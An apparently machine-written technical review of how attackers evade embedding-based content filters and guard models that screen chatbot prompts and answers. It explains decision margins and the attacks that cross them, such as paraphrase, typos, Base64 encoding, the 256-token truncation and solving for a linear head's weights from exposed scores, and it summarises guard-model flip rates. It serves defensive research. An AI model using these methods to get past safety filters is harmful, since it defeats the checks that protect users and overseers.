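# How attackers evade lightweight embedding-based content classifiers

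## What an embedding-based classifier is and what counts as evading it

A content filter is a program that decides whether to let a piece of text through, such as a comment posted to a forum, a question sent to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer. Many filters have two parts. The first is a general-purpose language model, usually one that anyone can download or rent, which turns the text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. The second part is a very simple classifier that uses the embedding to decide whether the text may pass. Only the classifier needs training, so these filters are cheap to build and easy to adapt to a new policy or language.

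Evading a classifier means changing a text that should be flagged so that the classifier passes it, while the text still serves its purpose. Spammers were already doing this to email filters around 2004 by padding their messages with innocent words. Counting evasions requires a more precise definition, which depends on how the classifier works.

### From message to verdict

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, set out a complete filter of this kind with its equations. Suppose a user types a question to a chatbot. Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder, the model that produces the embedding, then gives each token a vector of 384 numbers that also depends on the tokens around it. The filter averages these token vectors h₁, …, hₙ,

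e = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n,

and divides e by its own length to get x, a vector of length 1. Every message, long or short, ends up as a point on a sphere in 384 dimensions.

The encoder here is a public model with about 33 million parameters, and it is frozen, meaning that nobody changes those parameters when building the filter. The builder trains only the head, the small classifier on top. With logistic regression as the head, that means one weight for each of the 384 numbers and one constant b:

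z = w·x + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The score p lies between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks the message if p reaches a threshold, which Ahmed and colleagues set at 0.25. The filter adds 385 privately trained parameters to a public embedding model with 33 million parameters.

Ronchetti (2026) points out in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* that one popular encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, drops everything after the 256th token. The rest of a long document never reaches the classifier head, so the verdict depends only on the opening.

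Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate, the share of harmful texts that pass, but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the filter flags. In a logistic head, this changes the cutoff on z but not the weights. The condition p ≥ 0.25 is equivalent to z ≥ −1.10, and p ≥ 0.03 is equivalent to z ≥ −3.48. Ahmed and colleagues tested a boosted-tree head on 60 disguised prompts from one family, and it caught none at a threshold of 0.25 and all 60 at 0.03. They also report that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, so the lower threshold would produce no false positives. This seems inconsistent with the 95.2% precision they report for the same head at 0.25, since any precision below 100% means that some harmless prompts scored above the threshold.

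Researchers compare classifiers without fixing a threshold by using the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful text above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### The common heads

A linear support vector machine uses the same expression as logistic regression, w·x + b, but is trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. A centroid rule averages the embeddings of the harmful examples into one point and those of the harmless examples into another, then assigns a new text to the class whose point is nearer. With straight-line distance, this is also a linear head, because the squared terms in x cancel when one squared distance is subtracted from the other. All three classifiers therefore divide the embedding space with a flat boundary.

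A random forest instead consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a chain of tests to single numbers in the embedding, such as whether the 17th exceeds 0.02, and then votes. The score is roughly the share of trees that vote "harmful", so it changes in steps, which matters later for attacks that follow a slope. A nearest-neighbour rule is trained only by storing labelled examples. In the version Ronchetti describes, the filter keeps 50 examples of each class, finds the 13 closest to the new text, and weights each one's vote by 1/d, where d is its distance from the text, so closer neighbours count for more.

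No single type of head performs best in every study. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, found that random forests did much better than logistic regression. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, sorted harmful Arabic prompts into seven categories and found that logistic regression did better with every encoder they tried. The choice of encoder usually matters more than the choice of head. In *LionGuard* (2024), a study of a moderation filter for Singapore, a linear head, boosted trees and a small neural network had areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.819, 0.816 and 0.792 on the same embeddings. The same linear head scored 0.083 with a poorly suited encoder.

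### Two neighbouring designs

Much of the published evidence on evasion concerns a different kind of filter, the guard model. This is a language model, usually with a billion parameters or more, fine-tuned to judge whether a text is safe. Fine-tuning changes the parameters that process the text, so the model's representation of the text is fitted to the safety task. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests four guard models, including Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, and notes that they work from the raw text alone.

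Another design puts a simple head on the chat model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes the prompt. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) uses logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines as heads. This design requires the defender to have access to the chat model's internals, and outsiders often cannot compute the same vectors, as they could with a public encoder.

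Some classifiers fall between these categories. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, cut a small language model off at a middle layer and trained a linear head with as few as 769 parameters on its output. The truncated model is effectively a frozen encoder when it runs separately, but the same head is an activation classifier when it runs inside the chat model. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, combine a nearest-neighbour score from activations with one from ordinary embeddings. A result from any of these designs may carry over to a frozen encoder with a simple head, but that requires evidence.

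### An early example, and how to read its numbers

Ayub and Majumdar described their study as the first, to their knowledge, to test embedding-based classifiers on malicious prompts. They focused on prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a developer's instructions to a chat model. They pooled six public datasets and removed duplicates, leaving 467,057 prompts, of which 109,934 (23.5%) were malicious. They embedded every prompt with three encoders (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, gte-large and all-MiniLM-L6-v2). They then trained logistic regression, boosted trees and a random forest on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

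The random forest on OpenAI's embeddings did best, with an AUC of 0.764, precision of 0.867, recall of 0.870 and F1 of 0.867. Precision is normally the share of flagged texts that are malicious, recall is the share of malicious texts that the classifier flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reported recall follows this definition, the forest missed 13% of malicious prompts.

The reported precision and recall must be averages over both classes, harmless prompts included. If they covered only malicious prompts, which make up 23.5% of the total, they would imply a false positive rate of about 4%. A classifier that catches 87% of malicious prompts at that rate has an AUC of at least 0.87 × 0.96, or about 0.83, regardless of how it performs at other thresholds. The reported AUC is well below this.

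Ayub and Majumdar do not state how they averaged. The figures fit if they weighted each class by its size and computed the AUC from the final yes-or-no verdicts instead of the scores. In that case the recall of 0.870 is plain accuracy, and the AUC is the midpoint between a, the share of malicious prompts caught, and b, the share of harmless prompts passed:

0.235a + 0.765b = 0.870,  (a + b) / 2 = 0.764.

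The solution is a ≈ 0.56 and b ≈ 0.96, which means the forest missed about 44% of the malicious prompts and flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. These rates are a reconstruction, but they imply a weighted precision of 0.866, close to the reported 0.867. A filter that passed every prompt would have scored 0.765 on the same "recall".

The comparison with rival detectors needs the same caution. One fine-tuned detector, built on a much smaller language model than the usual guard, has a reported recall of 0.988, a precision of 0.762 and an AUC of 0.500. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the precision of random guessing equals the share of the data that belongs to the predicted class. Harmless prompts made up 76.5% of the data, which is close to the detector's precision. The 0.988 therefore seems to be the share of harmless prompts that the detector let through, and it seems to have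 let through nearly all the malicious ones as well.

Ayub and Majumdar's random forest missed more than four in ten malicious prompts, even though nobody had altered them to evade it.

### What later systems achieved

Later filters did better, though unevenly. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, trained random forests on frozen embeddings to detect jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a chat model out of its safety training. Their two main forests differed only in the encoder, yet the error rates swing widely between test sets:

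| Test set | Snowflake encoder: missed / wrongly flagged | NVE5 encoder: missed / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Galinkin and Sablotny's own | 21.9% / 0.9% | 23.8% / 0.9% |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% / 0.2% | 29.7% / 4.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% / 0.4% | 0.3% / 14.3% |

Galinkin and Sablotny regard JailbreakHub as the most realistic of the three. It also comes from the same research team's collection as most of their training data, which may explain much of the 4.4%. Their work became NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, a random forest offered for commercial use. It takes an embedding from either of these two encoders and returns a verdict with a probability.

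For *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) put a small neural network of 0.85 million parameters on OpenAI's largest text encoder and trained it on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. On a benchmark of Singlish, the local mixture of English, Chinese and Malay, it reached an F1 of 88.1%, well above the larger guard models, which they tested without further training. The Singapore government now uses it. Ahmed and colleagues report that Reflex-Guard's logistic head caught 94.7% of harmful prompts, with an AUC of 0.984.

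Figures like these can overstate how well a classifier works when each class comes from its own source. Ahmed and colleagues took all their harmless prompts from one collection and all their harmful training prompts from another, so a head could score well partly by telling the collections apart. Such a filter can do worse without any attack, simply because prompts come from a source it was not trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how large the drop can be, using classifiers on a chat model's activations. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same 18 datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it.

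### What counts as evasion

In an evasion, the classifier flags the original text but passes a version that the attacker has altered using permitted kinds of changes. The encoder, head and threshold are the same for both versions. The altered text still serves the original's purpose, so the policy still calls for flagging it.

Because of the first condition, an attack's success rate should count only texts that the classifier caught before the attack. If a tester reworded 100 malicious prompts and ran them through Ayub and Majumdar's random forest, around 44 would pass even if the rewording had no effect.

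What attackers can do depends heavily on what they know. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attackers by knowledge, and its usual terms fit these filters well. A white-box attacker knows the encoder, head and threshold. This is plausible, since Tan and colleagues have published LionGuard 2's trained head, although its encoder runs on OpenAI's servers, where outsiders can obtain embeddings but not parameters. A grey-box attacker knows only the encoder. This is the natural case for filters of this design, because the encoder is often a public model named in the filter's documentation. Such an attacker can work out exactly where any draft will land in embedding space, but not which side of the boundary it will fall on. A black-box attacker sees only whether a text passes or is blocked, and each attempt requires a query that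 the operator may notice.

A definition of evasion should also state which changes the attacker may make. Altering two characters is a different task from rewriting the message or adding a page of other text, so a claim that a filter is robust means little unless it specifies the edits and the number of attempts allowed. What the edited text must preserve depends on who receives it. A human reader on a forum must still understand the insult or threat, while a chat model must still give the reply that the original request was meant to get.

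Filters also fail without any evasion. A classifier can simply make a mistake and pass a harmful text that its writer never altered. The traffic can also change. AlDahoul and Zaki built a logistic head on data in which 80% of prompts were unsafe, and its accuracy was 96%. On the final test set, which was half safe and half unsafe, performance fell so far that they replaced the head with a nearest-neighbour rule, which reached 85%. The new mixture cannot explain the whole drop. On the earlier data, the head missed about 3% of unsafe prompts and flagged 12% of safe ones, which would still give 92.5% accuracy on a half-and-half mixture, so the prompts themselves must have differed as well. Longer prompts can also make a filter less accurate. In Ronchetti's tests of kNNGuard, the writers of the long prompts were not trying to evade it, but the AUC of its activation half still fell from 0.777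 on short prompts to 0.587 on those above 1,000 tokens (with the chat model Qwen3.5-4B), while the embedding half held up at 0.811.

The encoder can also change while the traffic stays the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) models a case where a provider updates the encoder but the operator keeps the old head, so the head receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. Poisoning is deliberate, like evasion, but it happens earlier. The attacker slips misleading examples into the training data to produce a faulty head, whereas an evader changes only the text and leaves the classifier as it is.

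### Two hard cases

Whether scrambled text that passes a filter counts as an evasion depends on who or what will read it. If an attacker scrambles a threat on a forum until no reader can make it out, it is no longer a threat, so passing it is arguably correct and not an evasion. But a chat model may still be able to follow a request that people cannot read. Many can decode Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits that people cannot read at sight. Ahmed and colleagues tested their classifier on 100 harmful prompts in Base64, and it caught 7% of them without a decoding step and all of them with one. The 93% missed without decoding were evasions only if the chat model would have understood and acted on them, which the detection rate does not measure. A test therefore overstates the attack if it counts every scrambled text that passes as a success, and understates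 it if it excludes everything a human cannot read.

Evasion is harder to judge for borderline texts because it is unclear whether they should be flagged at all. AlDahoul and Zaki name disagreement among annotators as a main limitation of their data. Tan and colleagues labeled their training texts using the three language models that agreed best with a panel of six people, so a "harmful" label there estimates what those six would have said. If half the raters would have allowed the original text, a small edit that flips the classifier's verdict shows little more than that the text lay near the boundary. An edit can also turn a clear case into a borderline one. An attacker who replaces an open insult with a hint may have evaded the filter, or may have written something milder that the policy allows.

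Testers can handle this by applying the definition strictly. They can count only originals that raters clearly agreed to flag, show the altered versions to raters who have not seen the originals, and report split votes separately. This costs money, but a tester who replaces the raters with an automatic similarity score is relying on another model, which may well be the same kind of encoder as the one under attack.

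## How far a text lies from the decision boundary

Editing a text moves its embedding, and an evasion succeeds when the embedding crosses the boundary where the head's decision changes. The text's margin is the distance from its embedding to that boundary. For a linear head, anyone who knows the weights can compute the margin exactly. The number of edits needed to cover that distance depends mostly on the encoder.

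### The margin of a linear head

Let e be the unit-length embedding of a text and s = w·e + b its score, and suppose the filter blocks the text when s is above 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. If an edit shifts the embedding by a vector δ, the score changes by

w·δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos φ,

where ‖ ‖ stands for length and φ is the angle between the shift and the weight vector w. The score falls fastest when the shift points straight against w, so that cos φ = −1. The shortest shift that brings a positive score down to 0 therefore has length

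margin = |s| / ‖w‖.

For an embedding of 768 numbers, a head with ‖w‖ = 4 and a text with a score of s = 1.2, the logistic formula gives a probability of 0.77, and the margin is 1.2 / 4 = 0.3. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). A distance of 0.3 corresponds to c = 1 − 0.09/2 = 0.955, so no rewrite with a similarity to the original above 0.955 can cross the boundary. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.90 might cross it, but it might also move along the boundary or away from it.

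A text can have a high probability and still lie close to the boundary. Multiplying w and b by four makes every score four times as large without moving the boundary. The text in the example would then score 4.8, with a probability of 0.99, but its margin would still be 0.3. Changing the threshold moves the boundary. With the original w and b, Reflex-Guard's threshold of 0.25, or s = −1.10, increases the text's margin to 0.57. It also puts every harmless text that still passes 0.27 closer to being flagged.

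### Random and aimed shifts

A shift in a random direction hardly changes a linear head's score. The squares of the d numbers in a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and each number has a typical size of 1/√d. All directions are equally likely, so the part of the vector that lies along w also has a typical size of 1/√d. In the example, a random shift of length 0.3 changes the score by about 4 × 0.3 / √768, or 0.04. A shift of the same length straight against w changes it by 1.2, which is √768 or about 28 times as much. The ratio grows with the dimension because a random shift is spread over more directions, and only the one along w affects the score.

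Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that random noise must be about √d times as long as the margin to change a linear classifier's decision. In the example, that length is 8.3, more than four times the diameter of the sphere on which the embeddings lie. For an attacker who can choose the best shift within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor is √(d/m), so control over 1% of the dimensions reduces it to 10. Similar bounds hold for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example of a linear classifier whose decision can be changed by an aimed shift of length 0.1 in any number of dimensions. The random noise this classifier tolerates grows with the number of dimensions, and in 2,500 dimensions it is at least 15 times as large as the aimed shift.

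Real edits fall between random noise and perfectly aimed changes. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the √d factor for several kinds of noise, assuming the weight vector w is random. Training instead fits w to directions in which harmful and harmless texts differ, and rewording a text may well move its embedding along those directions. In the example, an edit that shifts the embedding by 0.3 could therefore change the score by anything from almost nothing to 1.2, so a tester has to measure the change.

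### How many edits a margin is worth

Let L be the encoder's sensitivity, the largest distance that a single permitted edit can move an embedding. Then k edits can move it by at most kL, so changing the decision takes at least margin / L edits. With a margin of 0.3 and an L of 0.1, two edits are never enough, but three might be. L must hold for every partially edited text as well as the original.

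*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves a general rule, which the paper calls "somewhat trivial". If the classification head's decision stays the same within a distance ε of an input's embedding, and the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor L, then the whole classifier's decision stays the same within ε/L of the input. For text, the distance between inputs has to be defined separately. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

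*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives an upper bound on how sensitive small convolutional networks that read text character by character are to character edits. The bound multiplies one factor for the head's weights, one for each convolutional layer and one for the table that turns characters into vectors. Certified defences use bounds like this in their proofs. The method does not cover transformers, the architecture of most modern text encoders, because their sensitivity has no general upper bound and because they first group characters into tokens.

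Measurements give a rough estimate of L, or at least a lower bound. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) reports how much small edits changed all-MiniLM-L6-v2's embeddings of sentences, many of them apparently very short, such as "He was happy." The distances in the last column are calculated from the formula above.

| Edit | Average cosine similarity | Corresponding shift |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.775 | 0.67 |
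| Synonym | 0.828 | 0.59 |
| Different word form | 0.881 | 0.49 |
| Variant spelling | 0.956 | 0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.983 | 0.18 |

Each typo changed about one character, and a typical typo moved the embedding more than twice as far as the margin in the example. L is the maximum, so it must be at least as large as these averages. For short sentences, margin / L is therefore below 1, and the guarantee does not cover even one typo.

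One typo may still not be enough to evade the filter, because the effect of a shift depends on its direction. This encoder produces 384 numbers, and with ‖w‖ = 4, a shift of 0.67 changes the score by 2.7 if it points straight against w but by only about 0.14 if its direction is random. The text in the example needs a change of 1.2. An attacker who can see scores can try many typos and keep the one that lowers the score most. If typos moved embeddings in random directions, the best of 1,000 would lower the score by about 0.44, and three such typos might be enough.

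One edit should matter less in a longer text. *Latent Undertow* (2026) measures how typos change activations inside chat models, not ordinary embeddings. A single typo rotated the activation at its own position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but within about ten tokens the effect had fallen below 15% of that. If text encoders behave similarly, a typo would only slightly change an embedding that a filter averages over 200 tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that shorter sentences were harder to prove safe against any one-character edit. In their film-review data, the sentences their method could verify averaged 127 characters, and the rest averaged 98.

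The size of an embedding shift also does not reflect how much a text's meaning has changed. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "not" into a long sentence about grant funding reversed its meaning, but the two embeddings had a similarity of 0.98. This is a shift of 0.2, less than a third of the shift from a typical typo in the table. A margin of 0.3 around the original sentence would include its negation, so a wide margin can force the filter to classify two texts the same way when they should be classified differently.

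### Centroids, neighbours and forests

A centroid head's flat boundary lies halfway between the two class averages. Khan and colleagues use a formula that also works when each class has several such reference points, or prototypes. The decision cannot change within a radius of

½ (distance to the nearest prototype of the other class − distance to the nearest prototype of the text's own class).

If these distances are 1.1 and 0.9, the safe radius is 0.1. The true margin can be larger. For example, if there are only two prototypes and they are 0.5 apart, it is 0.4.

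A nearest-neighbour head treats every stored example as a prototype. When only the closest example counts, the boundary is made of flat pieces, and one harmless example among many harmful ones creates a pocket where harmful texts pass. Letting more neighbours vote closes most of these pockets. With 13 equal votes, the safe radius is half the difference between the distance to the seventh-nearest example of the other class and the distance to the seventh-nearest example of the text's own class. Ronchetti's distance-weighted votes bend the boundary, so this formula does not hold exactly for them.

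*HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stored examples with up to 300 cluster averages per class and compares a text with the ten nearest averages in each class. Rotating an embedding by 5.7 degrees, a shift of about 0.1, moved the score 60% as far with 300 averages per class as with 30,000 stored examples per class. Averaging may also bring the scores of harmful and harmless texts closer together, so the smaller movement does not necessarily mean a wider margin.

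A random forest's tests divide the embedding space into boxes. The score changes only at the walls between boxes, so an attacker cannot find which direction to move in by making tiny changes and watching the score. But the walls may still be close to a text, because nothing in the forest's design moves them farther away. The numbers in a unit-length embedding of 768 dimensions have a typical size of 0.036, and a shift of length 0.3 can change 69 of them by 0.036 each at once.

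### Does a simple head make the classifier easy to evade?

It is tempting to conclude that a filter with a few hundred trained weights must be easy to evade. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An attacker can describe the boundary of a simple head completely, and the best direction of attack is the same for every text.
2. A short shift in that direction changes the decision, although a random shift of the same length would not.
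3. The attacker can write a text that produces such a shift and still serves its purpose.
4. A more complex head on the same embeddings would be harder to evade.

A linear head has a single best direction for moving a text's embedding across the decision boundary. This is a weakness because what an attacker learns from one text applies to all the others. If the filter reveals exact scores and the encoder is public, an attacker can use 769 suitable texts to solve for all 768 weights and the constant. Forests and nearest-neighbour heads have no single direction that works everywhere.

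Aimed shifts also have a real advantage over random ones, but the classifier's simplicity does not cause it. Fawzi and colleagues derived the same square-root factor for gently curved boundaries, so using a slightly curved boundary instead of a flat one would not remove the advantage.

Whether an attacker can write the required text depends on the encoder and on language. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an "embedding gap", meaning that most points in embedding space correspond to no sentence. The point 0.3 away from the example text, in the direction opposite w, is probably one of them. So although the margin rules out evasions closer than 0.3, it does not guarantee that one exists just beyond that distance.

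The main objection is that most of the sensitivity comes from the encoder rather than the head. A one-letter typo can move an embedding by 0.67. A linear head multiplies the part of that shift along its weight vector w by the same constant everywhere and ignores the rest. A non-linear head can be much steeper in some places than in others, so a small shift may change its score a lot. On this view, a simple head is, if anything, safer.

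Khan and colleagues' experiments show that the head matters, contrary to a strong reading of the objection. They trained small image encoders, froze them, and fitted a linear layer, a support vector machine and a nearest-prototype head to the same features. On handwritten digits, an attack had to change the pixels by 0.91 on average to flip the decision of either linear head, but by 1.57 for the prototype head. Training the encoder to be less sensitive raised these figures to 1.79 and 2.93. On small colour photographs, the less sensitive encoder gave the prototype head no advantage against this attack. They conclude that the head was the dominant factor overall.

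But their prototype head was no more complex than the others. It had one prototype per class, so its boundaries were also flat and differed only in where they lay. Training a head to widen the margin works by changing where the boundaries lie. Part of the gap may also come from the attacks, since some of them used a different loss function for the prototype head. The results are also for images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly, which has no equivalent in text.

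The evidence from text does not favour complex heads either. Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, sorted prompts into mathematics, code and general text using a chat model's activations. They had GPT-4o disguise 500 mathematics problems as programming tasks without changing the answers. One kind of classifier was a small neural network, and another compared each prompt with the statistics of each class. These are the shares of problems that each still recognised as mathematics:

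| Chat model | Classifier | No disguise | Light disguise | Medium disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Neural network, average of all tokens | 77% | 13% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neural network, last token only | 81% | 37% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Class averages | 94% | 79% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Neural network, average of all tokens | 64% | 27% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Neural network, last token only | 99% | 96% | 87% |
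| Llama-3.2-1B | Class averages | 78% | 57% | 32% |

With Qwen3-8B, the class-average rule held up far better than the neural network. With Llama-3.2-1B, the same type of network gave both the best and the worst results under light disguise, depending only on whether it used the last token or the average, so the features mattered more than the head there. Differences in features also confound the comparison between heads, because the class-average rule used every layer of the chat model and the neural network used only the last. Under the heaviest disguise, almost every classifier failed.

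A linear head can do well on rich features. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe was nearly as robust as separate fine-tuned classifiers against human attackers seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Li and colleagues tested two heads on frozen embeddings, disguising queries by swapping letters for digits and symbols. This lowered the AUC from 0.958 to 0.881 for the head that used 300 averages per class and from 0.955 to 0.884 for the one that used all the stored examples, so the more detailed head had almost no advantage.

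There is therefore little support for the premise that a more complex head would be harder to evade, and without it the argument does not show that simplicity is to blame. None of these experiments settles the question for text filters, because none trained a linear and a non-linear head on the same frozen text embeddings and attacked both in the same way. Such a test would take little compute, since the heads train quickly and the encoder needs no training.

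## Paraphrase: the same meaning in other words

A paraphrase expresses the same meaning in different words of the same language. It is probably the easiest change for an attacker to make, because any chat model will write one on request and the result reads normally. Paraphrase differs from three related changes. A euphemism replaces a plain term with a hint that the reader has to decode. Bassani and Sanchez include such "veiled expressions" in their tests of 15 guard models in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. A change of style keeps the content but alters the voice, for example by turning a plain sentence into legal prose. Translation puts the text into another language.

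Filters do not react to these changes equally. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. All of them are language models, not simple heads on frozen encoders. The study reworded or translated only the user's request and did not change the action being judged, so it measured sensitivity to wording, not evasion. English paraphrases changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a control edit that altered only spaces. Translation had a larger effect than paraphrasing on every guard that reacted at all, up to 10.5 points for one guard when the request was in Swahili.

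The results of a paraphrase test also depend on how well someone checks that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. *Say It Another Way* (2025), which proposes a way of auditing language models with paraphrases, warns that generating them without constraints can change the meaning.

### Why paraphrase ought to fail

Paraphrase threatens filters that look for fixed phrases. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built a filter from eight phrase patterns and had a language model write 300 paraphrases of attacks, telling it to avoid the original trigger words. The share of attacks blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The test was small and used mock-up services, but it shows the weakness that embeddings are meant to remove. According to API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the documentation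 for one commercial filter, rephrased attempts can match a stored example even if they share no keywords with it.

Developers typically train text encoders on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, so that the embeddings of each pair are close together and those of unrelated sentences are farther apart. The embedding of a paraphrase should therefore be close to that of the original flagged text, and the classifier head should flag it too.

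The last step does not follow, because two nearby points can lie on opposite sides of a boundary. Training only requires a paraphrase to be closer to the original sentence than unrelated sentences are, and the encoder's developers did not know where someone would later draw the boundary. Even swapping one word for a synonym typically moves a short sentence's embedding about twice the 0.3 margin in the earlier example.

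With that margin, a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.90 crosses the boundary only if it shifts the embedding within about 48 degrees of the most effective direction, which random shifts almost never do. Paraphrase should therefore work mainly when a text is already near the boundary or when rewording consistently moves texts in the direction that the head measures. The second case could happen if the harmful training examples are mostly blunt and the harmless ones mostly polite. The head then partly measures bluntness, and a polite rewrite will lower the score.

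Two studies suggest that embeddings depend on wording in this way. *PTEB* (2025) scores text encoders on paraphrased versions of standard tests. Average scores fell on 18 of the 20 datasets in one set, which the study attributes partly to encoders relying on shared words instead of meaning. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) ranks chatbot answers by how close their embeddings are to the average embedding of known safe answers. Across four encoders, this worked less well than simple measures of style, and it sometimes ranked unsafe answers as safer. Adding unsafe examples for comparison improved the ranking.

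### Guard models that change their verdict

The most detailed study of plain paraphrase is *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which tested guard models with between one and nine billion parameters. It covered two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. The study used Qwen 1.5 4B, a small chat model, to answer prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, then to paraphrase each answer several times and judge which paraphrases kept the meaning.

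Each guard gave every answer a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original answers into confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), confidently safe (0.75 or more) and ambiguous (in between). They then counted how often at least one paraphrase got the opposite verdict:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
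| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The first column, which is the one that matters to an attacker, shows that between 36% and 75% of the answers a guard confidently flagged had at least one paraphrase that it passed. An answer counts if any of its several paraphrases passed, so the chance of success for a single paraphrase is lower. If each paraphrase independently had a 6.7% chance of passing, ten of them would give a 50% chance that at least one did. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who can try several wordings and see the guard's verdicts.

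The percentages in the first column also rest on very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos do not give the group sizes, but those for Llama Guard can be reconstructed from the flip rates. The paper reports these rates for the original groups, for answers split only at 0.5, and after a rescaling of the scores that moves answers between groups without changing any verdict. The whole numbers that fit all these percentages are 9 of 18 confidently unsafe answers for the 8B model and 21 of 28 for the 1B model, out of about 2,050 answers each. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 26% to 74% and 55% to 89%, are too wide to rank the two models. The contrast with confidently safe answers is secure, though, since the 8B model flagged a paraphrase of only about 5 of some 2,000.

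Some of the flips may be correct, because some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos say that their judge model reached over 90% precision on a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, but only at very strict settings, where it recognised fewer than 7% of the true paraphrases. At its ordinary setting, precision was 64%. Precision on the study's own paraphrases could well be higher, because they came from a model that had been asked to preserve the meaning, whereas only a quarter of the pairs in the standard set were close in meaning. But near misses are harder to spot than unrelated sentences.

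Some of the published pairs are doubtful paraphrases. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90, but the second sentence allows authorised visitors in. In another pair, a demand to shut disabled people out of society became a recommendation to separate them for their own protection, and the score rose from 0.26 to 0.87. A policy against hate speech should probably still cover the milder version, but human raters might disagree.

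Guards also classified harmless text as unsafe. One gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe, although both are refusals. Pinneri and Louizos wrote sets of refusals by hand, so no judge model was involved, and tested them after many different prompts. With Llama Guard 3 8B, every wording averaged above 0.95, but after particular prompts some rewordings scored more than 0.9 lower than the original refusal. The guard was instructed to judge only the answer, but its input also included the prompt, which evidently influenced the score.

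### Training for consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned each guard to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. This requires no human labels. For each set of paraphrases with scores p₁, …, pₙ, they compute one target t and minimise the average distance from it:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n.

The result depends heavily on how the training target t is chosen. Suppose the guard scores five wordings of a harmful answer at 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98, correctly blocking the first three and wrongly passing the last two. The mean of all five scores is 0.51, just above the threshold, so training towards the mean would teach the guard to pass every wording.

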